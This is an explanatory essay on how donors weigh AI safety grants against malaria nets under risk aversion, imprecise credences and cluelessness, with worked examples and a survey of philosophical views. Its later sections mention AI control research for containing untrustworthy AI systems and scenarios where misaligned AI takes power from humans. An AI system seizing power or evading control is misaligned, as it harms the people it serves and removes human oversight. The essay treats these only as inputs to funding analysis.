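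The chance that the $1 million both saves humanity and leads to that future is 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, a fifth of the chance that Bostrom's mugger keeps his word. Tarsney therefore concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who maximizes expected value and doesn't mind relying on tiny probabilities. For anyone else, the case may depend on plausible but debatable claims about the world.

One of those claims concerns the price of reducing the risk. If $1 million raised the chance of surviving the thousand years by one in a million, or $100 million per basis point, safety would be about 60 times as good as health spending even if humanity stayed on Earth and faced a 1 percent risk every year. Donors can reject fanaticism and still fund AI safety if they believe that price, but probably not if they believe Tarsney's.

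### Two kinds of risk aversion

Some people would rather save 10 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 9 or 11. Whether this risk aversion counts against donating to AI safety depends on whether they dislike risk to the world or the risk that their own donation achieves nothing.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which Beckstead and Thomas describe, makes it possible to compare the two. In this theory, a person multiplies a benefit by some function of the probability of getting it, rather than by the probability itself. A cautious person might square the probability, so that a 90 percent chance of a benefit counts as 81 percent.

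Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, including anyone bed nets have saved from malaria. A donor can spend $10,000 on nets and save two people, or spend it on lowering the chance of that catastrophe by 10⁻⁸.

| Value in lives | Nets | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected value | 1.8 | 80 |
| Averse to risk in what happens to the world | 1.6 | 144 |
| Averse to risk in the donor's own effect | 1.6 | 0.0000008 |

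In the second row, the donor squares the probability that humanity survives. Adding 10⁻⁸ to a probability of 0.9 raises its square by 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is worth 144 lives. Safety work acts like insurance because it makes the worst outcome less likely, and cautious people value insurance at more than its average payout. This assumes that extinction is the worst outcome. If humanity could survive into a future full of suffering, a cautious person would also have to give extra weight to that possibility.

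In the third row, the donor squares the probability of making a difference, so one in 100 million becomes one in 10¹⁶, and nets are 2 million times better. Such a donor would also dislike the AI megaproject in Rethink Priorities' model, because the project almost never made a difference.

The effect of this second kind of caution depends on the size of the donation. For a foundation spending $1 billion on the same terms, nets are only about 20 times better than safety work, because squaring a 1 in 1,000 chance reduces it much less than squaring the small donor's chance does. This caution also doesn't rule out fanaticism. If about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ lives depended on preventing the catastrophe, slightly more than in Bostrom's Earth-only estimate, the small donor would still choose safety.

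Aversion to the risk of causing harm can also make a donor turn down a change that improves one person's chances and worsens no one's. Suppose a coin toss will decide the fate of eleven people. If it lands tails, ten of them will live, and if it lands heads, all will die. The donor can change the arrangement so that all eleven live on heads and all die on tails. The eleventh person's chance of survival then rises from zero to 50 percent, while everyone else's stays at 50 percent. But if the coin lands tails, the donor will have caused ten deaths, and someone sufficiently averse to that risk will leave the arrangement alone.

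## Imprecise credences as an alternative to point estimates

A donor who squares probabilities out of caution still has to start with a probability. Some philosophers think the evidence is often too weak to support one. They argue that people should then hold a less definite belief, which requires a different rule for making decisions.

### A set of probabilities

A person with an imprecise credence has a set of probability functions instead of one. Each function assigns a number to every claim the person has a view about. One function might give a grant a 40 percent chance of reducing existential risk, another 55 percent and another 70. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each function represents one member's opinions.

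People often shorten the set to a range, such as 0.4 to 0.7 for the credence that the grant helps, but this loses information. If the grant must either help or harm, the credence that it harms runs from 0.3 to 0.6. Someone who saw only the two ranges might combine a 0.7 chance of help with a 0.6 chance of harm, but no function in the set assigns both.

Someone with an imprecise credence who is torn between 0.4 and 0.7 declines to average them. Giving each figure half the weight and using 0.55 would be a precise credence, however uneasy the person felt about it. An imprecise credence also differs from a confidence interval, which shows how precisely data allow us to estimate a quantity in the world, such as the share of child deaths that malaria nets prevent. Nor is it a spread of outcomes. Rethink Priorities' simulations produced both benefits and harms, but they drew all of them from one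 stated set of odds, much as a roulette wheel does.

### Why thin evidence might call for a range

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives a good example of thin evidence before arguing against imprecise credences. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no statistics on such bags, and a 54 percent chance that the next object is toothpaste seems no better supported than 18 or 91 percent.

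Forecasts of AI catastrophe raise the same difficulty. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100, but someone who considered the same arguments and gave 5 percent would not have made an obvious mistake. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, thinks imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence." In his view, the evidence doesn't support an exact number, so even a cleverer person with the same evidence shouldn't choose one.

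Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines asking a friend about the chance of rain and hearing "0.50496847". Most people would find this answer silly. Clifton argues that they have therefore accepted some imprecision and can only argue about how much. But rejecting the eighth digit involves far less imprecision than being unable to choose between 0.4 and 0.7.

An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg suggests that many people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if the chance of blue is below one-third, and the second only if it is above one-third, so no single credence explains both. A person who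 dislikes unknown odds and whose credence in blue runs from zero to two-thirds can consistently make both choices. But this pattern has been less common in some experiments, and some economists think people simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage.

### One grant under four rules

Suppose a $10 million grant will either lower existential risk by one basis point or raise it by one, perhaps because the research also speeds up AI development. With 8 billion people alive, one basis point is worth 800,000 lives. If p is the credence that the grant helps, then

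expected lives saved = 800,000 × p − 800,000 × (1 − p) = 800,000 × (2p − 1)

If p ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, the result ranges from −160,000 to +320,000 lives. The same money would save 2,000 lives if spent on malaria nets, at $5,000 per life saved.

A donor whose single best guess is 0.55 expects the grant to save 80,000 lives, 40 times as many as nets would, and funds it.

Maximality excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every function in the set. The grant is better than nets if p is 0.7 and worse if p is 0.4, so the donor may choose either. Maximality rules out keeping the money, because nets save 2,000 more people than doing nothing, whatever the value of p.

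E-admissibility, a test proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if it is the best one according to at least one function. The grant and nets both pass. The difference from maximality appears if the donor considers giving $5 million to each. If half the money has half the effect, this saves between −79,000 and +161,000 lives. If splitting the money also wastes a little on paperwork, the split is never the best option, so E-admissibility excludes it, but maximality permits it because neither the full grant nor nets alone is better at every value of p.

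Worst-case maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest value is −160,000 for the grant and 2,000 for nets, so the donor chooses nets, and would do so even if the top of the range were 0.99. The Hurwicz rule is less pessimistic because it takes a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values. It favors the grant if the highest value gets more than about 34 percent of the weight.

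Now suppose the donor learns enough to raise the bottom of the range from 0.4 to 0.51. The grant then saves at least 16,000 lives in expectation, eight times as many as nets, so it is the better choice under all the rules.

| Rule | Credence of 0.4 to 0.7 | Credence of 0.51 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Single best guess of 0.55 | Grant | Grant |
| Maximality | Grant or nets | Grant |
| E-admissibility | Grant or nets | Grant |
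| Worst-case maximin | Nets | Grant |

The grant and the nets are equally good when p is 0.50125. Imprecision affects the choice between them only if the range for p includes values on both sides of this point.

For this reason, imprecision about the size of the risk often doesn't matter. For example, the $100 million program described earlier, which removes 1 percent of the extinction risk from AI, beats bed nets whether that risk is 0.12 percent or 25 percent.

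Imprecision about whether a grant helps or harms is more serious, and higher stakes don't remove it. If there will be 100 future people for every person alive, the $10 million grant saves between about −16 million and +32 million lives. The number of lives saved by nets is now tiny compared with either figure, but the rules give the same answers as before.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for acting on imprecise credences is acceptable. Suppose someone will receive two offers, one immediately after the other, and knows this in advance:

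- Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains tomorrow and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. If the person's credence in rain ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, Bet A's expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and Bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. When the bets are judged separately, maximality and E-admissibility both permit the person to accept or refuse each one. The person may therefore refuse both and give up a certain $5, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

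The person could avoid this by betting as if the chance of rain were 0.45, the middle of the range, but that brings back an exact number the evidence doesn't support. They could also become more confident of rain after refusing Bet A, but refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather. Or they could plan to take Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga objects that for someone who cares only about money, Bet B has the same possible gains and losses whether or not they refused Bet A. The earlier refusal therefore can't make Bet B compulsory.

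Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that the argument does not work against worst-case maximin. A person who follows this rule can foresee that they would take Bet B after taking Bet A, because that turns a possible loss into a certain gain, and that they would refuse Bet B after refusing Bet A. They therefore take both. But maximin has the strange consequence that people must sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

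The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that permit refusing both bets. They note that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods are comparable, which seems too strong. Some people who compare charities still support the argument, including Grilo (2026), in a post also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*.

A funder could make the same mistake by reviewing applications one at a time. Suppose one grant does good if governments pause AI development and a smaller amount of harm if they don't, while another does the same harm if they pause and the same good if they don't. Each grant might look optional alone, but funding both is certain to do more good than harm. A funder who compares whole budgets will notice this, because funding both is better than funding neither according to every probability function in the funder's set. Comparing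 budgets doesn't answer Elga's point about someone who has already refused the first bet, but it prevents the mistake whenever the funder can see both applications in advance.

### What evidence does to a range

New evidence can make an imprecise credence wider, an effect that philosophers call dilation. Roger White illustrates it with a fair coin. A person knows nothing about a certain claim. Someone else writes the claim on one side of the coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and then paints over the coin to hide which side is heads. Before the toss, the person's credence in heads is exactly 0.5.

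Suppose the coin lands with the claim facing up. It has landed heads only if the claim is true, so the credence in heads must now match the credence in the claim, which ranges from 0 to 1. The credence in heads would have widened in the same way if the denial had landed facing up. White objects that seeing which side is up seems to give no evidence about whether the coin landed heads, and that the person knew beforehand that they would lose a well-founded credence of 0.5.

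A funder could face a similar problem with a grant that has exactly a 50 percent chance of success. A reviewer likes the grant, but the funder has no idea how reliable the reviewer is. If the reviewer is right 90 percent of the time, the chance of success rises to 90 percent, and if the reviewer is right 10 percent of the time, it falls to 10 percent. The funder's credence now ranges from 0 to 100 percent, even though it seems more sensible to ignore the reviewer.

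Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that ignoring the reviewer means assuming the reviewer is right exactly half the time, which the funder also has no evidence for. Each probability function in the set is also updated correctly on the news. These points explain the widening, but it is still a drawback. Free information never makes decisions worse on average for someone with a single probability function, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that dilation partly undermines this result.

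An imprecise credence can also fail to change at all. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. This leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, so a credence that runs from 0 to 1 still does after any amount of ordinary evidence. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* raises this problem for people who include every credence function compatible with the evidence.

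The statistician Peter Walley accepted that someone in complete ignorance can't learn, but pointed out that near-ignorance still allows learning. Suppose a credence runs from 0.01 to 0.99, and someone finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true. The range becomes 0.09 to 0.999, and a second, independent piece of equally strong evidence raises the lower end to just over 0.5. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, also argues that this inability to learn, known as belief inertia, is not an issue for a large class of imprecise credences.

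In the grant example, a little evidence could settle the matter. If the credence that the grant helps runs from 0.4 to 0.7, evidence that is 1.51 times as likely when the grant helps as when it harms would raise the bottom of the range above 0.50125. But it is difficult to find evidence that is favorable under every function in the set.

### Where the range ends

A range of 0.4 to 0.7 replaces one exact number with two, and the evidence gives no reason to choose 0.4 over 0.39. Putting a range around each end doesn't help, because those ranges would also have ends. Near the break-even point, the choice of endpoint affects the decision. Under maximality, a donor whose range starts at 0.501 may choose either the grant or nets, while a donor whose range starts at 0.502 must choose the grant.

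The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the objection by treating a set of probabilities as a model, which should be only as detailed as its purpose requires. Calculating the tides requires including the moon's gravity, for example, but calculating a cannonball's path doesn't, and neither requires including Venus. DiGiovanni (2025) adds in *Should you go with your best guess?* that beliefs are vague and any formal version of them will be somewhat arbitrary, but that a range is less arbitrary than a single number.

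That is a reasonable defense as long as nobody treats the ends of the range as exact. A grantmaker can move them by a few hundredths and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the range was too rough to base the decision on.

Ranges are also harder to score. The Brier score gives forecasters their best expected result when they report exactly what they believe. Mathematicians have proved that no scoring rule with a single-number output can reward honesty in this way when credences are imprecise. A funder who pays for forecasts therefore has a practical reason to ask for exact probabilities, even from forecasters who don't fully believe the numbers they give.

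### A precise number with its resilience

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) recommends keeping the exact number and reporting how much it might change. Someone might write 0.37 and add that another hour of thought would probably double or halve the figure. Replacing 0.37 with "fairly unlikely" would discard information without telling readers how uncertain the writer was.

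Resilience can distinguish thin evidence from good evidence even when the probability is the same. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and a second coin has never been tossed. A person who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely gives both coins a 50 percent chance of heads. If each then lands heads once, the person's estimate rises to 50.5 percent for the first coin and 67 percent for the second.

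Under Lewis's method, a grantmaker considering the $10 million grant would write down a credence of 0.55 and add, for example, that a month of research would be equally likely to move it to 0.4 or 0.7. The addition helps the grantmaker decide whether to wait. Funding the grant now saves 80,000 lives in expectation. If research moved the credence to 0.7, the grantmaker would fund the grant and save 320,000 in expectation. If it moved the credence to 0.4, they would buy nets instead and save 2,000. The average is 161,000, so waiting roughly doubles the expected result if the research is cheap and the delay does no harm.

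If no further research is possible, though, the grantmaker funds the grant just as if the 0.55 came from a thousand similar grants. People can use resilience to decide when to look for more evidence, but it doesn't justify preferring known odds to unknown ones, so it won't satisfy someone who thinks the source of the 0.55 should affect the final decision.

### Declining to give a best guess

DiGiovanni objects to treating the best guess as a belief. In one example, a person tries to work out whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk. A pause could give safety research time to catch up, but it could also mainly restrain careful developers and let reckless ones overtake them. After much thought, the person can't say that a pause is more likely to help, more likely to harm, or equally likely to do either. If forced to guess, they would say "help", but the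 guess feels arbitrary.

Small improvements show how an imprecise credence differs from thinking the two results are equally likely. DiGiovanni imagines that an open letter supporting a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. If the signatures count for something, someone who had been exactly balanced should now favor a pause, but someone with an imprecise credence may still be undecided. Similarly, if the $10 million grant became $1 million cheaper, the donor could save another 200 people by spending that $1 million on nets, but this is tiny compared with a range of −160,000 to +320,000.

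Giving every value from 0.4 to 0.7 equal weight would be simpler and would produce 0.55, but the result depends on how someone describes the problem. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one meter. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's sides are shorter than half a meter is 1 in 2. If all face areas are equally likely, the chance is 1 in 4, and if all volumes are, it is 1 in 8.

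DiGiovanni quotes a good argument from Lewis for trusting exact guesses anyway. Forecasters' exact probabilities do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, so similar judgment should be better than nothing for choosing between actions. DiGiovanni replies that this record may not carry over to the effects of a decision on a world transformed by AI, and that such decisions depend on many uncertain quantities at once. This reply is convincing for the far future but weaker for nearer questions, such as whether AI companies will adopt a safety method, because forecasters can learn from the results.

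Under DiGiovanni's approach, the grantmaker would write down the range of 0.4 to 0.7 and note that expected lives saved do not determine whether the grant or nets would be better. The grantmaker would give another reason for the choice, such as a duty to help people who are suffering now or a rule against risking serious harm. DiGiovanni also suggests spending more time on how to make decisions in such cases. More research into AI might not help, since a study that settles one question can leave the sign of the total effect as unclear as before.

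DiGiovanni isn't certain that people should be this undecided about a pause, and argues mainly that they are allowed to be. A funder therefore still needs specific reasons for giving a particular grant a range that crosses the break-even point. In the extreme case, which philosophers call cluelessness, a donor has no adequate basis for judging whether an action is better or worse than the alternative.

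### Good enough across most of the range

Engineers and policy analysts who face similar problems often look for a plan that works acceptably in most plausible futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organization RAND developed computer methods for finding such plans. In one study, he and a coauthor compared climate policies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions and found conditions in which a carbon tax combined with technology subsidies did better than a tax alone.

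Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2022) examines the decision rule behind this work, which they call robust satisficing. The decision maker sets a threshold for an acceptable result and chooses the option that meets it according to the largest share of the functions in the set. Mogensen and Thorstad object that under E-admissibility a single function can make an option permissible even if nearly all the others count against it, and that under maximin the choice depends entirely on the most pessimistic function.

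They compare the rule to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Under plurality voting, each function would vote only for the option it ranks first. If every value from 0.4 to 0.7 counts equally, the $10 million grant wins by 66 percent to 34. But suppose the applicant submits two nearly identical versions, and half of the grant's supporters slightly prefer one while the other half slightly prefer the other. Each version then gets about 33 percent of the vote, and nets win with 34. Approval voting largely avoids this, because a function that finds one version acceptable will usually accept the other too.

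Counting functions requires measuring their shares of the set, which looks a lot like assigning probabilities to them. If equal shares were probabilities, the functions' credences would average to a single credence of 0.55, and the imprecision would disappear. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the shares aren't probabilities if no function in the set is the one correct answer, but they aren't sure how many people this will persuade. Their reply also doesn't help researchers who say that the true probabilities exist but are unknown.

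For the grant, the choice of threshold matters even more than the shares. If an option only has to do no harm in expectation, nets pass under every function and the grant passes under two-thirds of them, so nets win. If an option has to save at least 50,000 lives in expectation, nets pass under none and the grant passes under 56 percent, so the grant wins. The grantmaker would have to write down the range, the weights and the threshold, and should set the threshold before calculating which option wins.

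## When it is unclear whether safety work helps or harms

The $10 million grant in the last set of examples could raise existential risk instead of lowering it. Whether real safety grants resemble this one depends on how the work might backfire and whether anyone can weigh those dangers against the benefits.

### Why the sign matters more than the size

Suppose a $100 million program could either remove or add one basis point of existential risk. With a 55 percent chance of helping, it would still save four times as many present lives in expectation as malaria nets would for the same money. If the chance is actually 45 percent, the program causes 80,000 deaths in expectation.

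An error about the value at stake changes the size of the estimate, but not whether it is positive or negative. A donor who expects a thousand times too many future people will overrate a helpful program a thousandfold, but will still be right that it does more good than harm. But if the donor mistakes a harmful program for a helpful one, their money makes the world worse, and the damage is greater if the future is larger.

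The balance also depends on how much harm a backfire would do. If a backfire does 30 percent as much harm as a success does good, as Rethink Priorities assumes by default, the expected value becomes negative only when backfires are more than three times as likely as successes.

### How safety work could backfire

Customers want AI systems that do what they ask, so a method that makes a system easier to control can also make it easier to sell. The usual example is training models on human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop and which made chatbots much more useful. Nobody knows how much this sped up AI development, or what companies would have used instead.

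Safety work could also persuade a company to release something dangerous. Suppose a developer will release any system with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe or less, and its new system has a 20 percent chance. Safety research lowers this to 5 percent, so the developer releases it. The research has raised the risk from zero to 5 percent if the developer would otherwise have held the system back, but lowered it from 20 percent to 5 percent if the developer would have released it anyway. On average, the research helps if there was more than a 25 percent chance that the developer would have released the system without it. That threshold is lower if a competitor would have released a similar system.

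Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, warns that people who try to make AI safe by outcompeting less careful rivals could bring about powerful AI before anyone agrees on how to control it. He also points out that publicizing a neglected danger can give malicious people ideas. Warnings about how powerful AI will become could similarly attract investors and engineers who want to build it.

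DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers AI control, which is research on limiting the harm an untrustworthy AI system can do. Adopting control methods might make companies complacent about whether their systems are trustworthy, and control research might draw people away from work that would have reduced the risk more.

These mechanisms are plausible, but there is little evidence of how large any of them is. Some people who make funding decisions take them seriously. *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it* (MichaelStJules, 2021) quotes Luke Muehlhauser, by then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. Whenever he investigated an AI-related project, Muehlhauser concluded that it was "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive." He therefore mostly funded knowledge and the training of talented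 people.

A safety researcher called Steve2152, who disclosed a conflict of interest, replied in the same discussion that Muehlhauser works mainly on governance and that technical research is less likely to backfire. He imagined two equally skilled teams with an hour to prepare for a new board game, one studying the rules and the other watching television. The first team gets no feedback on its plans, some of which may be bad, but he would still bet on that team.

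The comparison is fair for research that stays private. MichaelStJules was more worried about published research, which is available to every team, including reckless ones. Steve2152 thought many results, such as an analysis of what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI system's memory, would still be harmless under any plausible view.

He also pointed out that safety research includes finding out which approaches are too dangerous to use and developing tests to run on systems before their release. Governments need this knowledge to slow or regulate AI, since they can't enforce a law against releasing dangerous systems without some way to identify them. But a company can use the same test to reassure its customers, and the knowledge slows development only if someone has the power to act on a bad result.

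Another participant warned that people who have made AI safety their career, himself included, are probably biased toward thinking that it helps.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves argues that cluelessness about an action's total consequences is often harmless. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and everything those children later do. The actual effects won't cancel out. If 10,000 effects each add or subtract one unit at random, the total will be about 80 units away from zero on average. But for every story in which helping her leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The expected effects therefore cancel, and people can decide based on what they can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

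Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to think that an action's unforeseen effects will tend to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's main example is malaria nets. Saving children may increase the population, and a larger population could damage the environment or produce more inventions. These arguments aren't symmetric, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong.

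AI safety work has the same structure, because the argument that research makes AI less dangerous is not symmetrical with the argument that it makes AI more profitable.

### Nets have unknown effects too

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which then saved a child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for a seriously ill child. It argues that someone who wants to do the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, raising the probability of extinction by 1 in 10¹⁶ cancels the benefit of saving one child. Nobody can rule out that the charity's bed nets do this through their effects on population, technology or the environment. If the donor's credences are imprecise enough to include that possibility, neither charity is better under every probability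 function, so maximality permits giving to either.

Mogensen expects the same problem for work on extinction risks, including AI, because there is no good evidence that such work achieves its aims. He admits that he can't prove anyone's credences should be so spread out, and that he relies largely on intuition. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he doesn't know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

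Friederich thinks it is easier to judge whether mosquito nets do more good than harm than to judge this for AI safety work. Some causes have their effects only if countless other details are just right, as when a traffic delay leads to a particular child's birth. Others, like flipping a light switch, have the same effect under many conditions. Friederich argues that people can study the second kind of effect and ignore the first, because it is a case of "simple cluelessness", where there is no more reason to expect good results than bad ones. GiveWell has checked whether nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, disrupt local markets, cause unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits.

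Nobody can study AI safety work in this way, because there is no record of past catastrophes that it prevented or caused. This gives nets an advantage if the donor cares about the next few decades. But it doesn't answer Mogensen's argument, because none of GiveWell's four checks concerns the probability of extinction. A donor who counts 10¹⁶ future lives in favor of AI safety therefore can't ignore the effects of nets beyond the children they save.

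### Outcomes nobody can list

DiGiovanni argues that people who try to improve the whole future can't list every possible outcome, the way someone rolling a die can list all six numbers. This problem is called unawareness. They haven't thought of some outcomes at all, and they can describe others only vaguely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips and one that leaves humans 1 percent of it.

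*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) argues that to prefer an action for its total consequences, a person needs some reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all those consequences, would give it a higher expected value. A person whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no such reason, and the paper claims that everyone's understanding is too coarse for every pair of actions. On this argument, concern for the total good doesn't favor AI safety over bed nets, or either of them over doing nothing. People could still choose for other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

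DiGiovanni's 2025 essay gives a numerical example for AI control. In the example, the future could belong to AIs that have taken power from humans, to benevolent humans, to malevolent humans, or to none of these. Each row of the table changes one assumption and adjusts the probability of "none of these" to fit. The net effects are measured on an arbitrary scale of value.

| Assumption that changes | Before | After | Net effect before | Net effect after |
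|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future run by benevolent humans | 2.0 | 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Effect on the chance that AIs take power | −0.5 points | +0.5 points | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Effect on the chance of a benevolent human future | +0.2 points | +0.04 points | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni says openly that the numbers are made up, and considers this the point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. But the result depends on the ranges. In the first row, control research lowers the probability of an AI-run future, worth 0.7, by 2 percentage points, but raises the probability of a benevolent human future by only 1. Most of the other point goes to outcomes worth nothing, so the research does harm unless a benevolent human future is worth more than about 1.4, twice as much as an AI-run one. A donor who sees no value in an AI-run future gets a positive result with either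 figure, and a donor who cares only about people alive today can take that view if a takeover would kill those people. The second row is harder to dismiss, since it requires only that control research might make companies careless.

Greaves and MacAskill had already considered imprecise credences in their case for longtermism. They thought no reasonable set of probabilities would include one under which efforts to reduce AI risk save as little as one life per $100,000, though they found this less clear than the same claim about a single precise credence. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how easily such efforts can backfire, but neither side has data that would settle the disagreement.

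### Trusting the best guess

The simplest reply is to estimate the unknown effects anyway and act on the result. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as one of fragile credences, which more thought could easily change. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people have to bet one way or another whenever they act. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose is no reason to think one option is better. That is correct, since a person could choose by tossing a coin.

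A competition essay, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear when a person's understanding becomes too coarse for them to trust their best guess. DiGiovanni sets the limit where comparing the options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Buying a friend a present is well within that limit, but reasonable people can disagree about whether a safety grant is. Another entry, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, recommends starting with the reasons for and against a particular action instead of its effect on total welfare.

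Some people expect the effects they haven't thought of to cancel out. DiGiovanni objects that discovering a new danger should change what a person expects of the dangers still undiscovered, so the unknown effects can no longer be assumed to cancel out. One reader called this good news because a known bias can be corrected. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests biases in several directions, with no clear net effect.

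A donor who acts on a best guess may favor AI safety by a very small margin. If only present lives count, the $100 million program has a higher expected value than nets as long as its chance of helping is above 51.25 percent. Few people can tell that probability from 49 percent, so the donor may have to reverse the decision whenever a new argument appears.

### Preventing extinction and keeping options open

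Greaves responds by choosing projects designed to improve the far future, such as preventing extinction. If extinction is clearly bad, the donor at least knows to try to reduce the risk of it. This favors AI safety over bed nets, whose effect on extinction is incidental.

Friederich replies that even if survival is clearly the goal, it may be unclear which actions make it more likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more attractive, and research on dangerous pathogens could cause the outbreak it was meant to prevent. MichaelStJules doubts that survival is clearly good, because a surviving civilization might create suffering on an enormous scale. A donor who justifies a grant by the goal of survival has to assume both that survival is good and that the grant makes it more likely.

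Extinction is irreversible, so preventing it gives later generations time to work out what to do. Saving money and doing research also keep options open, because the donor doesn't have to decide now whether direct safety work helps. But the delay could be fatal if the danger arrives soon. DiGiovanni adds that more thinking may lead only to a project that is clearly better than doing nothing, but not clearly better than what the person would have done anyway. Training researchers, which Muehlhauser favored, is less neutral than it seems, because AI companies can hire the same people to build more powerful systems.

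### Setting aside the effects nobody can assess

Many people would choose to fund malaria nets over a Make-A-Wish treat because they know that nets save children and have no idea how either affects the distant future. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turn this intuition into a decision rule in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. Bracketing means leaving out the people for whom it is unclear which option is better and deciding on the basis of everyone else.

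In an example from Kollin and colleagues, a donor can buy nets worth 10 to one child or grant a wish worth 1 to another. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. If the donor grants the wish, the chance of running out is 30 percent, and the total expected value is 6. Kollin and colleagues put the chance at 30 to 80 percent with nets, but then nets never improve the future, and the wish is the better choice for future people. The example works if the range starts at 10 percent, because the total for nets then runs from −60 to 45 and neither charity is clearly better overall. If the donor ignores the future, nets are better by 10 to 1.

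One version of the rule considers each person separately, which can go badly wrong. Suppose option X gives Ann 1, Bob 4 and Carol 4. Under option Y, Ann gets nothing, and the toss of a coin of unknown bias determines whether Bob or Carol gets 10. It is unclear which option is better for Bob or for Carol, so this version leaves them both out and chooses X because it is better for Ann. But X is worth 9 in total, and Y is worth 10 however the coin lands. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. In this example the largest such group is all three people, so the rule chooses Y.

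Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, because each comparison may leave out different people. Someone with such rankings could keep paying to swap one option for another. Kollin and colleagues prevent this with a rule for planning a series of choices in advance, though they aren't confident that it is the best rule. DiGiovanni, a coauthor of the paper, also objects in the 2026 essay that the way people group the effects they can weigh seems arbitrary.

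Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favors helping people in the near future. AI safety can still qualify, because an AI catastrophe could kill people who are alive now. If a program clearly lowers that risk by one basis point per $100 million, it is 40 times as cost-effective as nets even when the donor counts only people alive today. But if the program might just as well speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, its effect on people alive today is also unclear, and the donor should buy nets.

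## How funders use explicit estimates and limit them

Funders have to approve or reject grants while these disputes go on. They can use written estimates, scores, rankings or the judgment of experienced staff. In AI safety they publish very few estimates. Defenders of explicit numbers think this is a mistake, because an unwritten judgment also relies on guesses.

### Why write down a guess?

In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, the blogger Alexander (2013) defends calculating with numbers like his estimate that life in North Korea is 37 percent as good as life in the First World, even though he doesn't believe the figure is objectively correct.

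Even a made-up number can help, because people often combine evidence badly in their heads. Suppose a funder guesses that 5 percent of new research teams produce something useful, and that a certain adviser praises 80 percent of the useful teams and 20 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 teams, the adviser would praise 40 useful ones and 190 others, so a praised team has only a 17 percent chance of being useful. A funder relying on intuition might put the chance near 80 percent. If the 5 percent guess is wrong and 10 percent of teams are useful, the right answer is 31 percent, which is still much closer to 17 than to 80.

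Explicit estimates also make it harder to ignore scale. A reviewer might give two projects 4 out of 5 for importance without noticing that one would help a hundred times as many people. Similarly, Sempere points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that scoring twice as high on a checklist doesn't make a project twice as valuable.

GiveWell says it builds cost-effectiveness models mainly because they help it compare programs and because working on them helps it think through the relevant issues (GiveWell 2017, updated April 2025). It considers cost-effectiveness the most important input into its evaluation of a program's impact but doesn't judge programs on that alone.

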